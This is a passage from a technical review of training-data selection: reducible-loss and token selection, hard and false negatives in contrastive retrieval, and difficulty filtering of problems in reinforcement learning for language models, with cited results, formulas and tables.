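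They then repeated the 12-hour test without counting the time spent on selection, so both models took the same number of steps. The run with selection took 5.3 times as long. Its validation loss was slightly lower (2.19 compared with 2.21), but so was its GLUE score (77.2 compared with 77.8). The time spent scoring examples therefore does not fully explain the disappointing result. Another possible reason is that each example was a passage of 128 tokens (words or pieces of words). A passage can contain both useful and unpredictable words, and averaging over them may hide the differences the rule relies on.

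Kaddour and colleagues also warn against comparing models partway through training, because networks usually perform best only after the learning rate has fallen to its final value. Counting steps to a target accuracy can amount to such a comparison. But the rule also gave higher final accuracy on Clothing-1M, so its success there does not depend on the step count.

### Selecting single tokens

In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) apply the same subtraction to individual tokens. They first tracked token losses while a 1.1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical web pages. The loss fell noticeably for only 26% of tokens. It stayed low for 51%, stayed high for 11% and rose for 12%.

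Their method trains on the 60% or 70% of tokens with the highest excess loss, which is the current model's loss minus a reference model's loss. The network still processes the whole text, but the losses on the other tokens are excluded from training. Ordinary training already computes a loss for every token, so the only extra scoring step is running the reference model.

Lin, Gou and colleagues use the same formula as reducible holdout loss, but their reference model has a different purpose. They trained it on 500 million tokens of carefully chosen mathematical text so that it favours tokens resembling that text, whereas Mindermann and colleagues trained theirs on a random sample to estimate what is learnable.

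Average accuracy on nine mathematics and science benchmarks rose from 21.6% to 38.1% for the model with 1.1 billion parameters, and from 55.8% to 66.2% for the one with 7 billion. After both versions were fine-tuned to solve problems with tools, the gaps narrowed to 6.2 and 2.7 points.

Much of the improvement probably came from the chosen text, since the ordinary models trained only on the web pages and had no access to it, even indirectly. When Lin, Gou and colleagues trained the reference model on the web pages too, the gain was between 1.5 and 3.3 points. The comparison is inexact because that experiment ranked tokens by the reference model's loss and uncertainty instead of excess loss. In another test, a 1.1-billion-parameter reference model guided a 7-billion-parameter model, and the average rose by only 0.9 points.

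Loss on the unselected tokens rose substantially during mathematical training. The researchers saw no harm from this, but a model could lose abilities that the reference text does not cover. They tested only models of up to 7 billion parameters, on fewer than 100 billion tokens, and suggest that very large models may learn to ignore useless tokens on their own.

### Choosing a batch together

Image–text models learn to match images with captions. Training compares each image with every caption in the batch, so a pair's loss depends on which other pairs are present. This breaks the assumption that examples can be scored separately. Evans, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2024), in *Data curation via joint example selection further accelerates multimodal learning*, therefore choose pairs for their combined reducible loss. Their method, JEST, builds each batch in stages:

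1. Draw up to 327,680 pairs at random.
2. Select 2,048 of them, favouring pairs with a high reducible loss on their own.
3. Rescore the remaining pairs in the company of those already selected.
4. Draw another 2,048, with probabilities proportional to exp(score), and repeat until the batch has 32,768 pairs.

JEST matched ordinary training on 3 billion examples after 1 billion when it discarded 80% of candidates, and after 0.67 billion when it discarded 90%. When pairs were selected separately, the benefit did not grow in the same way as more candidates were discarded. Selecting high-loss batches gave smaller gains, which faded sooner as the share discarded increased.

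Evans and colleagues also reduced the computation needed for scoring. When 80% of candidates are discarded, each step takes 2.3 times as much computation as an ordinary step if the reference scores are stored in advance. A variant called Flexi-JEST lowers this to 1.1 times by scoring images at low resolution and training on half of each batch at low resolution. The table compares their best versions with SigLIP, a leading model trained without selection. ImageNet accuracy measures image classification without task-specific training, and the COCO columns show how often the model finds the right match.

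| Model | Examples | Computation | ImageNet | COCO, image to text | COCO, text to image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 40 billion | 100% | 76.7% | 65.2% | 47.4% |
| JEST | 4 billion | 23% | 76.9% | 70.3% | 53.3% |
| Flexi-JEST | 4 billion | 11% | 75.8% | 68.0% | 51.2% |

The computation figures include scoring the examples but exclude training the reference model. If that model was trained on 2 billion examples, including its training would add about 5 percentage points, and the saving would still be large. Accuracy improved at matching images with captions but hardly changed on ImageNet.

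JEST's results depended heavily on the reference data. A reference model trained on 100 million strictly filtered pairs improved them by 2.7%, compared with 0.3% for one trained on a billion loosely filtered pairs, although the second was the better model on its own. As with Rho-1, the reference data determine which examples the method prioritises, so a group that is missing from them could be passed over even if it is common in the main training set.

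### Reference models in 2025 and 2026

*Model Steering* (2025) connects reducible loss with distributionally robust optimisation by replacing the ordinary loss in objectives such as CVaR with the loss minus a reference model's loss. It also proves generalisation bounds for the resulting objectives. Agarwal and Zhang's regret uses a similar subtraction for groups, and both methods depend on a good estimate of the achievable loss. *Model Steering* also notes that selecting the examples with the highest scores in each batch does not necessarily minimise the average of the highest scores over the whole dataset.

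Other work tries to avoid a separate, fixed reference model. *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that such a model requires a lot of compute and can bias the scores as training proceeds. It estimates the holdout loss through in-context learning, in which a language model uses examples in its prompt without changing its parameters, so the scores can change as the model learns. Mindermann and colleagues got worse results when they updated their holdout model, but they updated it by training on the selected examples. *ssToken* (2025) describes the gains from reference-based token selection as substantial but also calls for more practical methods.

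The scores seem more reliable for ranking tokens than for identifying harmful ones. In *Forgetting* (2025), which scores tokens by comparing two models, fine-tuning worked best when the top 70% to 80% of tokens by score were treated as useful. Using zero as the cut-off made performance worse, although a negative score should in theory mark a harmful token.

Researchers still use both the original rule and Rho-1 as baselines, and some comparisons now control more carefully for the compute and data each method uses. *Adaptive Data Selection for Text Classification* (2025) counts the time spent fitting the reference model, which Kaddour and colleagues left out. *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned* (September 2026) matches the number of tokens that competing methods keep, so that a method cannot appear better just because it trains on more text.

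## Which hard negatives help retrieval and contrastive models, and which are false?

The image–text models trained with JEST learn by contrastive training, as do many search systems, which match questions with text passages. Each example consists of a query, a match (the positive) and a set of presumed non-matches (the negatives). Training raises the query's similarity to the match and lowers its similarity to the negatives. The negatives are usually items that nobody has checked or marked as matching, so some are false negatives, which do match the query.

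### How the loss weights each negative

An encoder network turns the query and every item into vectors of length 1. The similarity s between two of them is their dot product, which lies between −1 and 1. Write s₊ for the similarity between the query and its match, and sⱼ for its similarity to negative j. The usual loss, known as InfoNCE, is

L = −log [e^(s₊/τ) / (e^(s₊/τ) + Σⱼ e^(sⱼ/τ))],

where τ is a positive constant called the temperature. This is the cross-entropy loss for picking the match out of the list. If Z is the denominator, then L = −s₊/τ + log Z, and the gradient for negative j is

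∂L/∂sⱼ = (1/τ) × e^(sⱼ/τ) / Z = Pⱼ/τ,

where Pⱼ is the probability of picking that negative. For the match, the gradient is

∂L/∂s₊ = −(1 − P₊)/τ = −(1/τ) Σⱼ Pⱼ.

The upward push on the match therefore equals the total downward push on the negatives, as Wang and Liu (2020) note in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*. The share of that push that falls on negative j is

rⱼ = e^(sⱼ/τ) / Σₖ e^(sₖ/τ), with the sum taken over the negatives.

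A softmax contrastive loss gives harder negatives more weight, even without mining. If one negative's similarity to the anchor is higher than another's by d, it gets e^(d/τ) times the weight, where τ is the temperature. Lowering τ increases this ratio.

The table shows four passages for the question of how many kilohertz are in a megahertz. The first three are based on real examples in *RocketQA* (Qu, Ding and colleagues, 2020), but the similarities are invented.

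| Passage | Treated as | Similarity | Share of push, τ = 1 | Share of push, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States that a megahertz is 1,000 kilohertz | Match | 0.80 | – | – |
| Explains "kilo" and "mega" and converts one unit to the other | Negative, but false | 0.78 | 42.7% | 85.7% |
| Describes processor speeds in megahertz | Negative | 0.60 | 35.7% | 14.2% |
| Discusses something unrelated | Negative | 0.10 | 21.6% | 0.1% |

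At the lower temperature, the unrelated passage has almost no influence, but most of the push falls on a passage that answers the question. *Model-Aware Contrastive Learning* (2022) derives the effect on the query's own vector, which moves in the direction

v₊ − Σⱼ rⱼ vⱼ,

where v₊ and vⱼ are the vectors of the match and the negatives. If the two correct passages have similar vectors, these terms nearly cancel, and much of what remains teaches the encoder to tell one correct answer from another.

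Wang and Liu measured how temperature affects image encoders. Each image's match was an altered copy, and all other images were negatives. The table gives the accuracy of a linear classifier fitted to the frozen encoder's features after training. SVHN consists of photographed house numbers, and ImageNet100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Dataset | τ = 0.07 | τ = 0.3 | τ = 1 | All negatives weighted equally | Nearest 4,095 negatives weighted equally |
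|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.8% | 83.3% | 82.2% | 74.8% | 84.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 51.8% | 56.4% | 48.3% | 39.3% | 55.7% |
| SVHN | 92.6% | 95.5% | 92.1% | 70.8% | 95.0% |
| ImageNet100 | 71.5% | 75.1% | 63.6% | 48.1% | 74.3% |

Accuracy peaked at a temperature of 0.2 or 0.3. Weighting all negatives equally, the limit of a very high temperature, lowered accuracy by 8 to 27 points compared with τ = 0.3, but most or all of that drop disappeared when training used only the nearest negatives. The benefit therefore comes from concentrating on hard negatives, either through the loss or by selecting them. When the loss concentrated on the single hardest negative, the limit of a very low temperature, the encoder learned nothing useful.

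The CIFAR-10 result also suggests that contrastive training can tolerate many false negatives if none of them dominates. Each image shares its class with about 5,000 of the 50,000 training images, so the nearest 4,095 negatives probably included many from the same class. The version that used them was still the most accurate in its row.

### Collapse and semi-hard negatives

The hardest negatives can cause trouble even when they are genuine. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015) found this with *FaceNet*, which learns to place photographs of the same person close together. Its loss compares three faces: an anchor, another photograph of the same person and a photograph of someone else. If d₊ and d₋ are the anchor's squared distances from the second and third faces, the loss is

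max(0, d₊ − d₋ + α),

with a margin α of 0.2. When they chose the hardest negatives early in training, the network could collapse and give every face the same embedding.

The formula suggests why. In a collapsed network, both distances are zero and every loss is exactly 0.2. A hardest negative that is closer to the anchor than the matching face has a loss above 0.2, so collapsing reduces the loss. Schroff and colleagues instead chose what they called semi-hard negatives, which satisfy

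d₊ < d₋ < d₊ + α.

If the matching face is at a squared distance of 0.5, the negative must be between 0.5 and 0.7. Its loss is then between 0 and 0.2, so collapsing would increase the loss.

They also searched for hard faces only within batches of about 1,800, because mislabelled and badly photographed faces would dominate the hardest examples in the whole training set. A photograph filed under the wrong name, for example, looks like an especially hard negative for other photographs of the same person.

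In *Embedding-based Retrieval in Facebook Search* (2020), models trained only on hard negatives did no better than models trained on random negatives. Facebook's engineers relied on semi-hard negatives when mining the full pool of results.

### Correcting the average without finding the errors

Random negatives can be false too. With ten equally common classes and 510 random negatives, about 51 share the query's class. Chuang, Robinson and colleagues (2020), in *Debiased Contrastive Learning*, correct for this without identifying which ones they are. Let π be the probability that a random item matches the query. The average of e^(s/τ) over all items is a mixture:

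average over all = π × (average over matches) + (1 − π) × (average over true negatives).

Solving for the last term gives

average over true negatives = (average over all − π × average over matches) / (1 − π).

The overall average comes from random items, and the average over matches comes from altered copies of the query image. The debiased loss multiplies the resulting estimate by the number of negatives and uses the product in place of the usual sum over negatives. With π = 0.1, an overall average of 2 and an average over matches of 7, the estimate is (2 − 0.7)/0.9 = 1.44. Sampling error can make the estimate too low, or even negative, so Chuang and colleagues never let it fall below its theoretical minimum, e^(−1/τ).

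The correction raised accuracy by 4.26 points on STL10, an image dataset with ten classes. On ImageNet-100, where a random negative is a tenth as likely to be false, it raised accuracy from 73.6% to 74.6%. For sentence embeddings, it helped on four of six tasks.

Robinson, Chuang and colleagues (2020) add a preference for hard negatives in *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples*. They change the distribution of negatives from p(x) to one proportional to

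e^(βs/τ) p(x),

where β controls the concentration on hard items. They do not need to draw new negatives, because weighting the existing ones has the same effect. The average over all items becomes

Σᵢ e^((β+1)sᵢ/τ) / Σᵢ e^(βsᵢ/τ),

and they change the average over matches in the same way before subtracting it. With β = 0, this is the debiased loss. With β = 1, two negatives contribute to the average in the same proportions as they would at half the temperature. For the kilohertz question at τ = 1, the false negative's share of the uncorrected average would rise from 43% to 51%, so the subtraction matters more.

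With 510 negatives, the method was 7.3 points more accurate than ordinary contrastive training on STL10 and 3 points more accurate on CIFAR-100. It beat the best debiased version by 3.2 points on STL10 and 1.9 on CIFAR-100. It needed 60 epochs on STL10 and 125 on CIFAR-100 to match the performance of ordinary training after 400. On CIFAR-10, the gain was slight and disappeared with more negatives.

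A larger β did not always help. To find out why, Robinson and colleagues used class labels to supply the correction with real matches instead of altered copies of the query image. Accuracy then rose steadily with β until it levelled off, which is good evidence that false negatives, rather than hardness itself, limit how far training can concentrate on the hardest items. The ordinary correction removes only some of the false negatives' influence because altered copies represent only some of the images in a class.

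### From keyword matches to self-mined negatives

In retrieval, the encoder has to find a few useful passages among millions. It encodes questions and passages separately, so it can compute all the passage vectors in advance. The negatives that take the least computation are the passages paired with other questions in the same batch, but these can be easy to reject, such as a passage about tendons for a question about megahertz.

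*Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020) introduced DPR, which added harder negatives chosen with BM25, a standard formula for scoring shared keywords. DPR picks a passage that scores highly for the question but does not contain the answer. One such negative per question improved results substantially, and a second gave no further improvement. Checking for the answer removes many false negatives, but it works only for questions with short, fixed answers. According to *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026), keyword search can also make a model rely on shared words and can miss confusing passages that use different words.

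ANCE, introduced in *Approximate Nearest Neighbor Negative Contrastive Learning for Dense Text Retrieval* (2020), takes negatives from the model's own mistakes, much as hard example mining does for detectors. After a warm-up on BM25 negatives, it draws one negative at random from the model's top 200 results for each match, and it repeats the search with updated passage vectors as training proceeds. In Qu and colleagues' comparison on Natural Questions, a set of questions from Google's search logs, ANCE found an answer in its top 20 passages for 81.9% of questions, compared with 78.4% for DPR and 59.1% for BM25. ANCE and DPR started from different language models, so the choice of negatives may not explain the whole difference between them.

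Repeated mining takes a lot of compute, and most leading embedding models in 2024 mined their negatives once, before training. *Beyond Recall Saturation* (2026), which compares mining strategies for legal search, also cautions that constantly refreshing negatives by increasingly complex rules changes the distribution of the training data as the model learns.

### RocketQA and the unlabelled answers

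Mining hard negatives from the top of the ranking assumes that unlabelled passages there are wrong. MS MARCO, a collection of questions from Bing's search logs, has 8.8 million passages but an average of only 1.1 labelled matches per question, because annotators looked at just a few passages for each. Qu and colleagues read top-ranked unlabelled passages for 100 of these questions and found that about 70% were correct or highly relevant.

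Their solution uses a cross-encoder, a model that reads the question and passage together. It is more accurate than comparing separate vectors but far too slow to run on millions of passages for every search. They use it only to clean the training data:

1. Train a retriever with negatives from other questions' matches.
2. Train a cross-encoder, drawing its negatives at random from the retriever's top 1,000 results.
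3. Retrieve the top passages for each training question, and keep as negatives only those that the cross-encoder scores below 0.1.
4. Train a new retriever with these negatives.

The table gives mean reciprocal rank on MS MARCO, multiplied by 100. Each question scores 1 divided by the position of its first labelled match, or zero if no labelled match is in the top ten, and the mean reciprocal rank is the average of these scores.

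| Negatives | Score |
|---|---|
| Other matches in the batch on one processor | 32.39 |
| Other matches in the batches on all eight processors | 33.32 |
| Hard negatives, unfiltered | 26.03 |
| Hard negatives, filtered | 36.38 |

Unfiltered hard negatives lowered the score by 7.3 points, and filtered ones raised it by 3.1. Hard negatives were therefore useful in this experiment, but the harm from the false ones among them outweighed the benefit.

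*Condenser* (2021) reports a conflicting result, in which its unfiltered hard negatives improved both its own retriever and an ordinary BERT retriever. The paper suggests that the Condenser model mined better negatives. This does not fully explain the conflict, since a better retriever should also find more of the unlabelled answers. The paper also estimates that cross-encoder filtering takes thousands of times more computation than mining, so filtering may not always be worthwhile.

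### How the false-negative rate changes with rank

False negatives become much more common towards the top of the ranking. If 100 of the 8.8 million MS MARCO passages answered a question, a random draw would produce a false negative about once in 88,000 times. Qu and colleagues found a rate of about 70% near the top of the ranking. Their filter also removed a larger share of higher-ranked passages. In their two published examples, the false negatives ranked first and second, and the usable hard negatives ranked ninth and fourteenth.

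False negatives can extend far down the ranking. *Hard Negatives or False Negatives* (2022) examined ANCE's top 50 results for one thoroughly annotated question from the TREC evaluations and found that 45 were relevant. MS MARCO's training questions have at most four labelled passages, and usually one. The TREC question probably has unusually many relevant passages, but for such questions, skipping the first ten or twenty results would not be enough to avoid false negatives.

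The rate also varies between datasets. *NV-Retriever* (Moreira, Osmulski and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to check the top-ranked negatives for two training sets, and it classified 38.8% as relevant in Natural Questions and 47% in Stack Exchange. The paper found that the rate generally rises with the number of passages searched, because a larger collection contains more unlabelled answers.

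A better retriever ranks relevant passages higher whether or not anyone has labelled them. Taking only the hardest negatives therefore also selects for relevant passages wrongly labelled as negatives, which is the same label-noise problem that occurs in classification.

### Score thresholds

The simplest safeguard is to skip the first few results. Another is to reject any negative whose similarity exceeds a fixed limit. Moreira and colleagues argue that neither takes account of how similar the known match is, and set the limit relative to it:

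keep a negative only if its score < 0.95 × the match's score.

For the kilohertz question, the limit is 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76. This removes the false negative, which scores 0.78, and keeps the processor passage, which scores 0.60.

They mined negatives with a seven-billion-parameter embedding model and trained a similar-sized retriever with each rule. The table gives the average nDCG@10 on 15 retrieval datasets. This score ranges from 0 to 100 and is higher when relevant passages appear nearer the top of the first ten results.

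| Rule for choosing negatives | Average score |
|---|---|
| Highest-ranked | 51.44 |
| Skip the first 10 | 54.66 |
| Score below 0.7 | 55.81 |
| Score at least 0.05 below the match's | 59.77 |
| Score below 95% of the match's | 60.55 |

With the same base model and training settings, the choice of negatives changed the score by 9 points. The 95% rule cut false negatives by 57% on Natural Questions and 50% on Stack Exchange, to rates of roughly 17% and 24%. In smaller tests, raising the limit above 95% lowered accuracy. A fixed limit was less dependable. A limit of 0.7 worked well for one base model but gave slightly worse results than no filtering when reused for another.

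Moreira and colleagues also compared sources of negatives while keeping the 95% rule. On three question-answering datasets, the average score was 50.0 with BM25 negatives, 52.5 with random ones and 58.1 with those from the best embedding model. The BM25 result contradicts DPR's, but the setups differ in several ways. For example, DPR checked for the answer text, and its best results used only one BM25 negative per question instead of four.

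*Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026) still applies the 95% rule, in this case to images of document pages. The rule depends on the known match having a sensible score. If an oddly worded match scored only 0.50, the limit would be 0.475, and the rule would discard the useful processor passage at 0.60. It would also keep a false negative that scored well below the match.

### Relabelling with language models

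A language model can instead judge each passage by its content. In *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini to look for false negatives in seven retrieval datasets totaling about 680,000 training examples. GPT-4o, a more expensive model, then rechecked the examples that GPT-4o-mini had flagged.

In their dataset table, 326,301 of 485,823 MS MARCO examples (67%) had at least one false negative, although their text gives 56%. The share was 33% for Natural Questions and about 3% for a dataset of scientific papers. These are shares of examples, and each MS MARCO example has about 25 negatives. Across all the datasets, 58% of the affected examples had only one false negative, so the share of passages that were false negatives was far below the 70% that Qu and colleagues found among top-ranked passages.

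Thakur and colleagues compared three ways to fix training examples that contain false negatives: discarding the whole example, removing only the false negatives, and relabelling the false negatives as matches. They tested the resulting models on 16 retrieval datasets from the BEIR collection and on AIR-Bench, a set of machine-generated tests in specialised fields such as law and healthcare. The table gives nDCG@10 out of 100 for two base models.

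| Training data | E5, BEIR | E5, AIR-Bench | Qwen2.5-7B, BEIR | Qwen2.5-7B, AIR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.8 | 36.8 | 50.4 | 34.8 |
| Affected examples discarded | 50.6 | 36.4 | – | – |
| False negatives removed | 51.1 | 37.4 | 50.2 | 34.8 |
| False negatives relabelled as matches | 51.5 | 38.6 | 51.8 | 36.5 |

Discarding the affected examples removed just over half of the training data but lowered the scores by only 0.2 and 0.4 points. Removing the false negatives helped E5 slightly but did not help Qwen. Most of the gain from relabelling therefore seems to come from the additional matches rather than from no longer pushing relevant passages away. On the seven BEIR datasets with no counterpart in the training data, relabelling raised the average by 2.0 points for E5 and 1.3 for Qwen.

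The gains are much smaller than those in *RocketQA* and *NV-Retriever*. One likely reason is that those studies started from the top-ranked passages, where false negatives are most concentrated. Cross-encoders gained an average of 0.8 points on BEIR, slightly less than retrievers.

The relabelling is also imperfect. On 670 pairs of questions and negatives, GPT-4o's agreement with human judges was 0.39, compared with 0.32 for GPT-4o-mini, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. One question asked which of two named magazines was about food, and GPT-4o accepted a passage about a third food magazine. In other cases the original label was wrong. For a question about when the top professional ice hockey league was founded, the labelled match gave 1997, the founding year of one of its teams, while a supposed negative gave the correct answer, 1917.

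*WebFAQ 2.0* (2026) cites earlier evidence that filtering with a language model removes false negatives more effectively than score thresholds do. *ARHN* (2026) relabels hard negatives with open-source language models, an approach Thakur and colleagues had proposed for cleaning datasets too large for GPT-4o.

Some false negatives come from how researchers build the dataset. The training pairs for *MoganColBERT-TR* (2026), a Turkish retrieval model, come from documents that its developers split into passages. A second passage from the same document naturally ranks near the top for the same title, although only the first is labeled as the match. Skipping a fixed number of top results does not reliably remove these passages, but developers could identify them by recording which document each passage came from.

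*CA-HNM* (2026) treats a document as a non-match only if it is incompatible with the query according to an explicit model of the subject. A high rank and the lack of a match label are not enough, although ordinary mining does not distinguish them from incompatibility. For example, a data sheet for a 24-volt motor is a true hard negative for a query that requires 12 volts, however similar the wording.

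## Does concentrating on hard examples help when training language models?

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across a huge body of text, then train it further to give good answers. Much of the 2025 and 2026 research on hard examples concerns one kind of further training, reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. The model writes several answers to each problem, without a worked solution to copy, and training makes the correct ones more likely. If a problem is so hard that every answer is wrong, the model learns nothing from it.

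### When a problem gives no signal

The usual method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), where a "group" is the set of answers to one problem, not a named part of the data. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an openly released training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives the formula. If the answers to a problem earn rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − the mean reward) / (the standard deviation of the rewards).

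Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of answers with a negative one. Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. If a share m of the answers is correct, each correct answer has an advantage of √((1 − m)/m) and each wrong one has −√(m/(1 − m)). These are 2.65 and −0.38 when one answer out of eight is correct, and 1 and −1 when four are. GRPO therefore already gives extra weight to rare correct answers.

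If all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The problem then has no effect on the model, however large a weight it has. For a problem that the model solves with probability p, the chance of a mixed result is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

| Solve rate | 8 answers | 16 answers | 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 15% | 47% |
| 5% | 34% | 56% | 96% |
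| 20% | 83% | 97% | 100% |
| 50% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

The formula is symmetrical, so a problem with a 95% solve rate gives mixed results as often as one with a 5% solve rate.

### Filtering by solve rate

As a model improves, it solves more of the problems on every attempt, so fewer problems in each batch contribute to its training. *DAPO* addresses this with dynamic sampling, which discards problems whose answers are all right or all wrong and draws new ones until the batch is full. *DAPO* trained a 32-billion-parameter model with 16 answers per problem and tested it on AIME 2024, a difficult school mathematics contest. Several other changes had already raised the score from 30% to 42%, and adding dynamic sampling raised it to 50%. That last gain might have been different if the changes had been added in another order.

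*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found the opposite. Once accuracy peaked at around step 75, dynamic sampling limited further improvement. The paper suggests the filter can remove a problem's correct answers and leave only the wrong ones. This cannot happen under *DAPO*'s rule, which keeps or drops all the answers to a problem together, so the cause remains unclear.

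A stricter filter also drops problems that the model almost always or almost never solves. Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested several cut-offs in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, using a 3-billion-parameter model and 16 answers per problem. They remeasured each problem's solve rate during training and replaced the dropped problems to keep the batch size constant. The table gives the average score on five mathematics benchmarks.

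| Problems kept | Average score |
|---|---|
| All | 26.3 |
| All except those never solved | 24.9 |
| All except those always solved | 24.2 |
| Any mixed result | 27.3 |
| Solve rate of 10% to 90% | 28.4 |
| Solve rate of 20% to 80% | 29.8 |
| Solve rate of 30% to 70% | 30.1 |
| Solve rate of 40% to 60% | 29.9 |

Keeping only problems in the middle range of difficulty worked best, and it also helped a 7-billion-parameter model, whose average rose from 39.6 to 41.8. At each of the six cut-offs tested, dropping problems from only one end did worse than not filtering. This is odd because the advantages are zero for problems the model never solves, so dropping those problems should do little harm. Differences of a point or two may therefore be chance. AIME scores move in steps of 3.3 points, and one step changes the five-benchmark average by 0.7.

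This filter excludes almost all hard problems. With 16 answers, a problem that the model solves 5% of the time passes the 30% to 70% filter less than once in a thousand attempts. Like self-paced learning, the filter postpones such problems until the model has improved. Bae and colleagues confirmed this by testing fixed copies of the model on the selected problems. Those selected later in training were harder for the copies. Measuring difficulty only once, before reinforcement learning began, gave no gain over using every problem.

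Training with the narrowest filter overtook unfiltered training in the fewest steps. But the model had to write so many answers to fill each batch that training could take longer overall.

Bae and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for middling problems. Training often includes a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the starting model. They measure how much a problem has to teach by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the starting model and the best model under that penalty, which is

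log(1 − p + p e^(1/β)) − p/β.

They state that this divergence is never less than p(1 − p)/(2β²), which is highest when the solve rate p is 50%. The inequality is wrong as stated, because at p = 0.5 and β = 1 the divergence is 0.120 and the bound is 0.125. The simpler formula is a good approximation when β is large, but with a weak penalty the exact divergence peaks at much harder problems, such as those with a solve rate of about 10% when β = 0.1. The better argument for choosing problems of medium difficulty is that a few samples are likely to include both successes and failures.

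### The case for the hardest problems

Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, reached a different conclusion. They asked which tenth of a pool of problems to train on when a developer can afford to annotate only that many. They measured difficulty once, before training, from five answers to each grade-school mathematics problem and ten to each puzzle about tracking shuffled objects. They then trained separately on the tenth with the lowest solve rates, the tenth with the highest, a tenth near the median and a random tenth, using the same number of training steps each time. The table gives the gain in test accuracy, in percentage points.

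| Task | Model | Easiest | Medium | Random | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 |
| Mathematics | Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 36.2 | 37.3 |
| Mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.4 | 39.4 | 40.3 |
| Shuffled objects | Qwen3-4B | 0.8 | −3.2 | −1.6 | 13.6 |
| Shuffled objects | Qwen3-14B | 3.2 | 10.1 | 12.5 | 22.4 |
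| Shuffled objects | Phi-4 | 29.6 | 28.8 | 28.8 | 32.8 |

Training on the hardest tenth gave the best results every time, but in mathematics it never beat a random tenth by more than 5 points. The leads on shuffled objects were larger, but each model there trained on only about 12 puzzles from a pool of 125, seeing each one about 80 times.

Pikus and colleagues also tested the Qwen3-4B models on 15 contest problems from AIME 2025. They counted a problem as solved if any of eight answers was correct. The model trained on the hardest tenth solved six problems (40.0%), and the starting model solved five (33.3%).

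The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they define hard differently. Bae and colleagues count a problem as hard if the current model rarely solves it, while Pikus and colleagues use problems that the starting model failed, many of which soon became solvable. When Qwen3-4B trained on the hardest mathematics problems, 34% of its training steps had mixed results, compared with 19% for random problems and 4% for the easiest. Across all models and subsets, a larger share of mixed results was associated with a larger gain. A score of zero out of five is weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem, since a model with a 20% solve rate gets that score about a third of the time.

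The pools of problems also differ in difficulty. A model can sometimes solve even the hardest tenth of grade-school problems, but it might never solve any of the hardest tenth of olympiad problems. Pikus and colleagues describe earlier work by Sun and colleagues (2025), who chose moderately difficult problems during training and reused recent answers. That method reached its target performance in 25% to 65% less time than ordinary GRPO.

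Using solve rates to save on annotation is also difficult in practice, because calculating a solve rate requires the correct answer, which the annotator was supposed to provide. A developer would have to estimate difficulty some other way, perhaps by how often the model's answers to the same question differ.

### Keeping the hard problems and sampling more

A developer can also keep the hard problems and sample more answers to each. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time needs 45 answers for a 90% chance of getting at least one right, and a model that solves it 1% of the time needs 230. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that *DAPO* inevitably discards most hard problems because it samples the same number of answers for every problem. *Reinforce-Ada* instead gives harder problems a larger share of the answers. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps dynamic sampling but increases the advantage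 of the rare correct answers to hard problems, so that each one has a larger effect on training.

*Dataset Mismatch Matters in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Zhang and Yao, 2026) chooses training problems by their effect on a separate target task instead of by difficulty alone. Its method learns how often to sample each problem from the model's accuracy on a small held-out set, and also penalises answers that add little information. The owner of the target data reports only overall results, so the target problems can stay private. Like reducible holdout loss, the method favours a hard problem only if learning it helps on other problems.

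### Wrong reference answers

A problem may also be unsolved because its reference answer is wrong. Suppose 2% of the reference answers in Pikus and colleagues' pool of 7,473 mathematics problems were wrong and the models almost never matched them. These problems, about 149 in total, would make up 20% of the hardest tenth if they all fell into it.

A problem with a wrong reference answer only wastes computation as long as none of the model's answers match the reference. But if one answer out of eight happens to match it, that answer gets an advantage of 2.65, the other seven get −0.38, and training pushes the model towards the mistake. Increasing the weight of rare successes makes this worse. Dropping problems with very low solve rates avoids most of the damage, but it also removes hard problems whose references are correct.

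A checker that rejects correct answers written in an unexpected form has a similar effect. To reduce such errors, *DAPO* used a language model to rewrite problems so that every answer was a whole number. If the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, for instance, the answer to the new problem was a + b + c.

### Worst-group training by difficulty

Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, adapt group DRO to this kind of training. Their groups are levels of difficulty, based on how often the model has recently found at least one correct answer in eight attempts. Problems change level as the model improves. The method keeps a running average of the loss at each level and multiplies the advantages of that level's problems by

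exp(η × the running average),

where η sets how sharply the weights respond. Averaging the loss within a level prevents common levels from getting more weight just because they contain more problems.

Three models were trained on about 14,000 mathematics problems. The scores below are the average percentage of benchmark problems that a model answered correctly at least once in eight attempts.

| Model size | Ordinary GRPO | Weighted difficulty levels | Reallocated answers |
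|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| 4 billion | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| 8 billion | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

In a smaller test on the MATH benchmark, accuracy in the worst group rose from 33.9% with ordinary GRPO to 39.6%. A simpler version of group DRO, using fixed classes, reached 37.7%.

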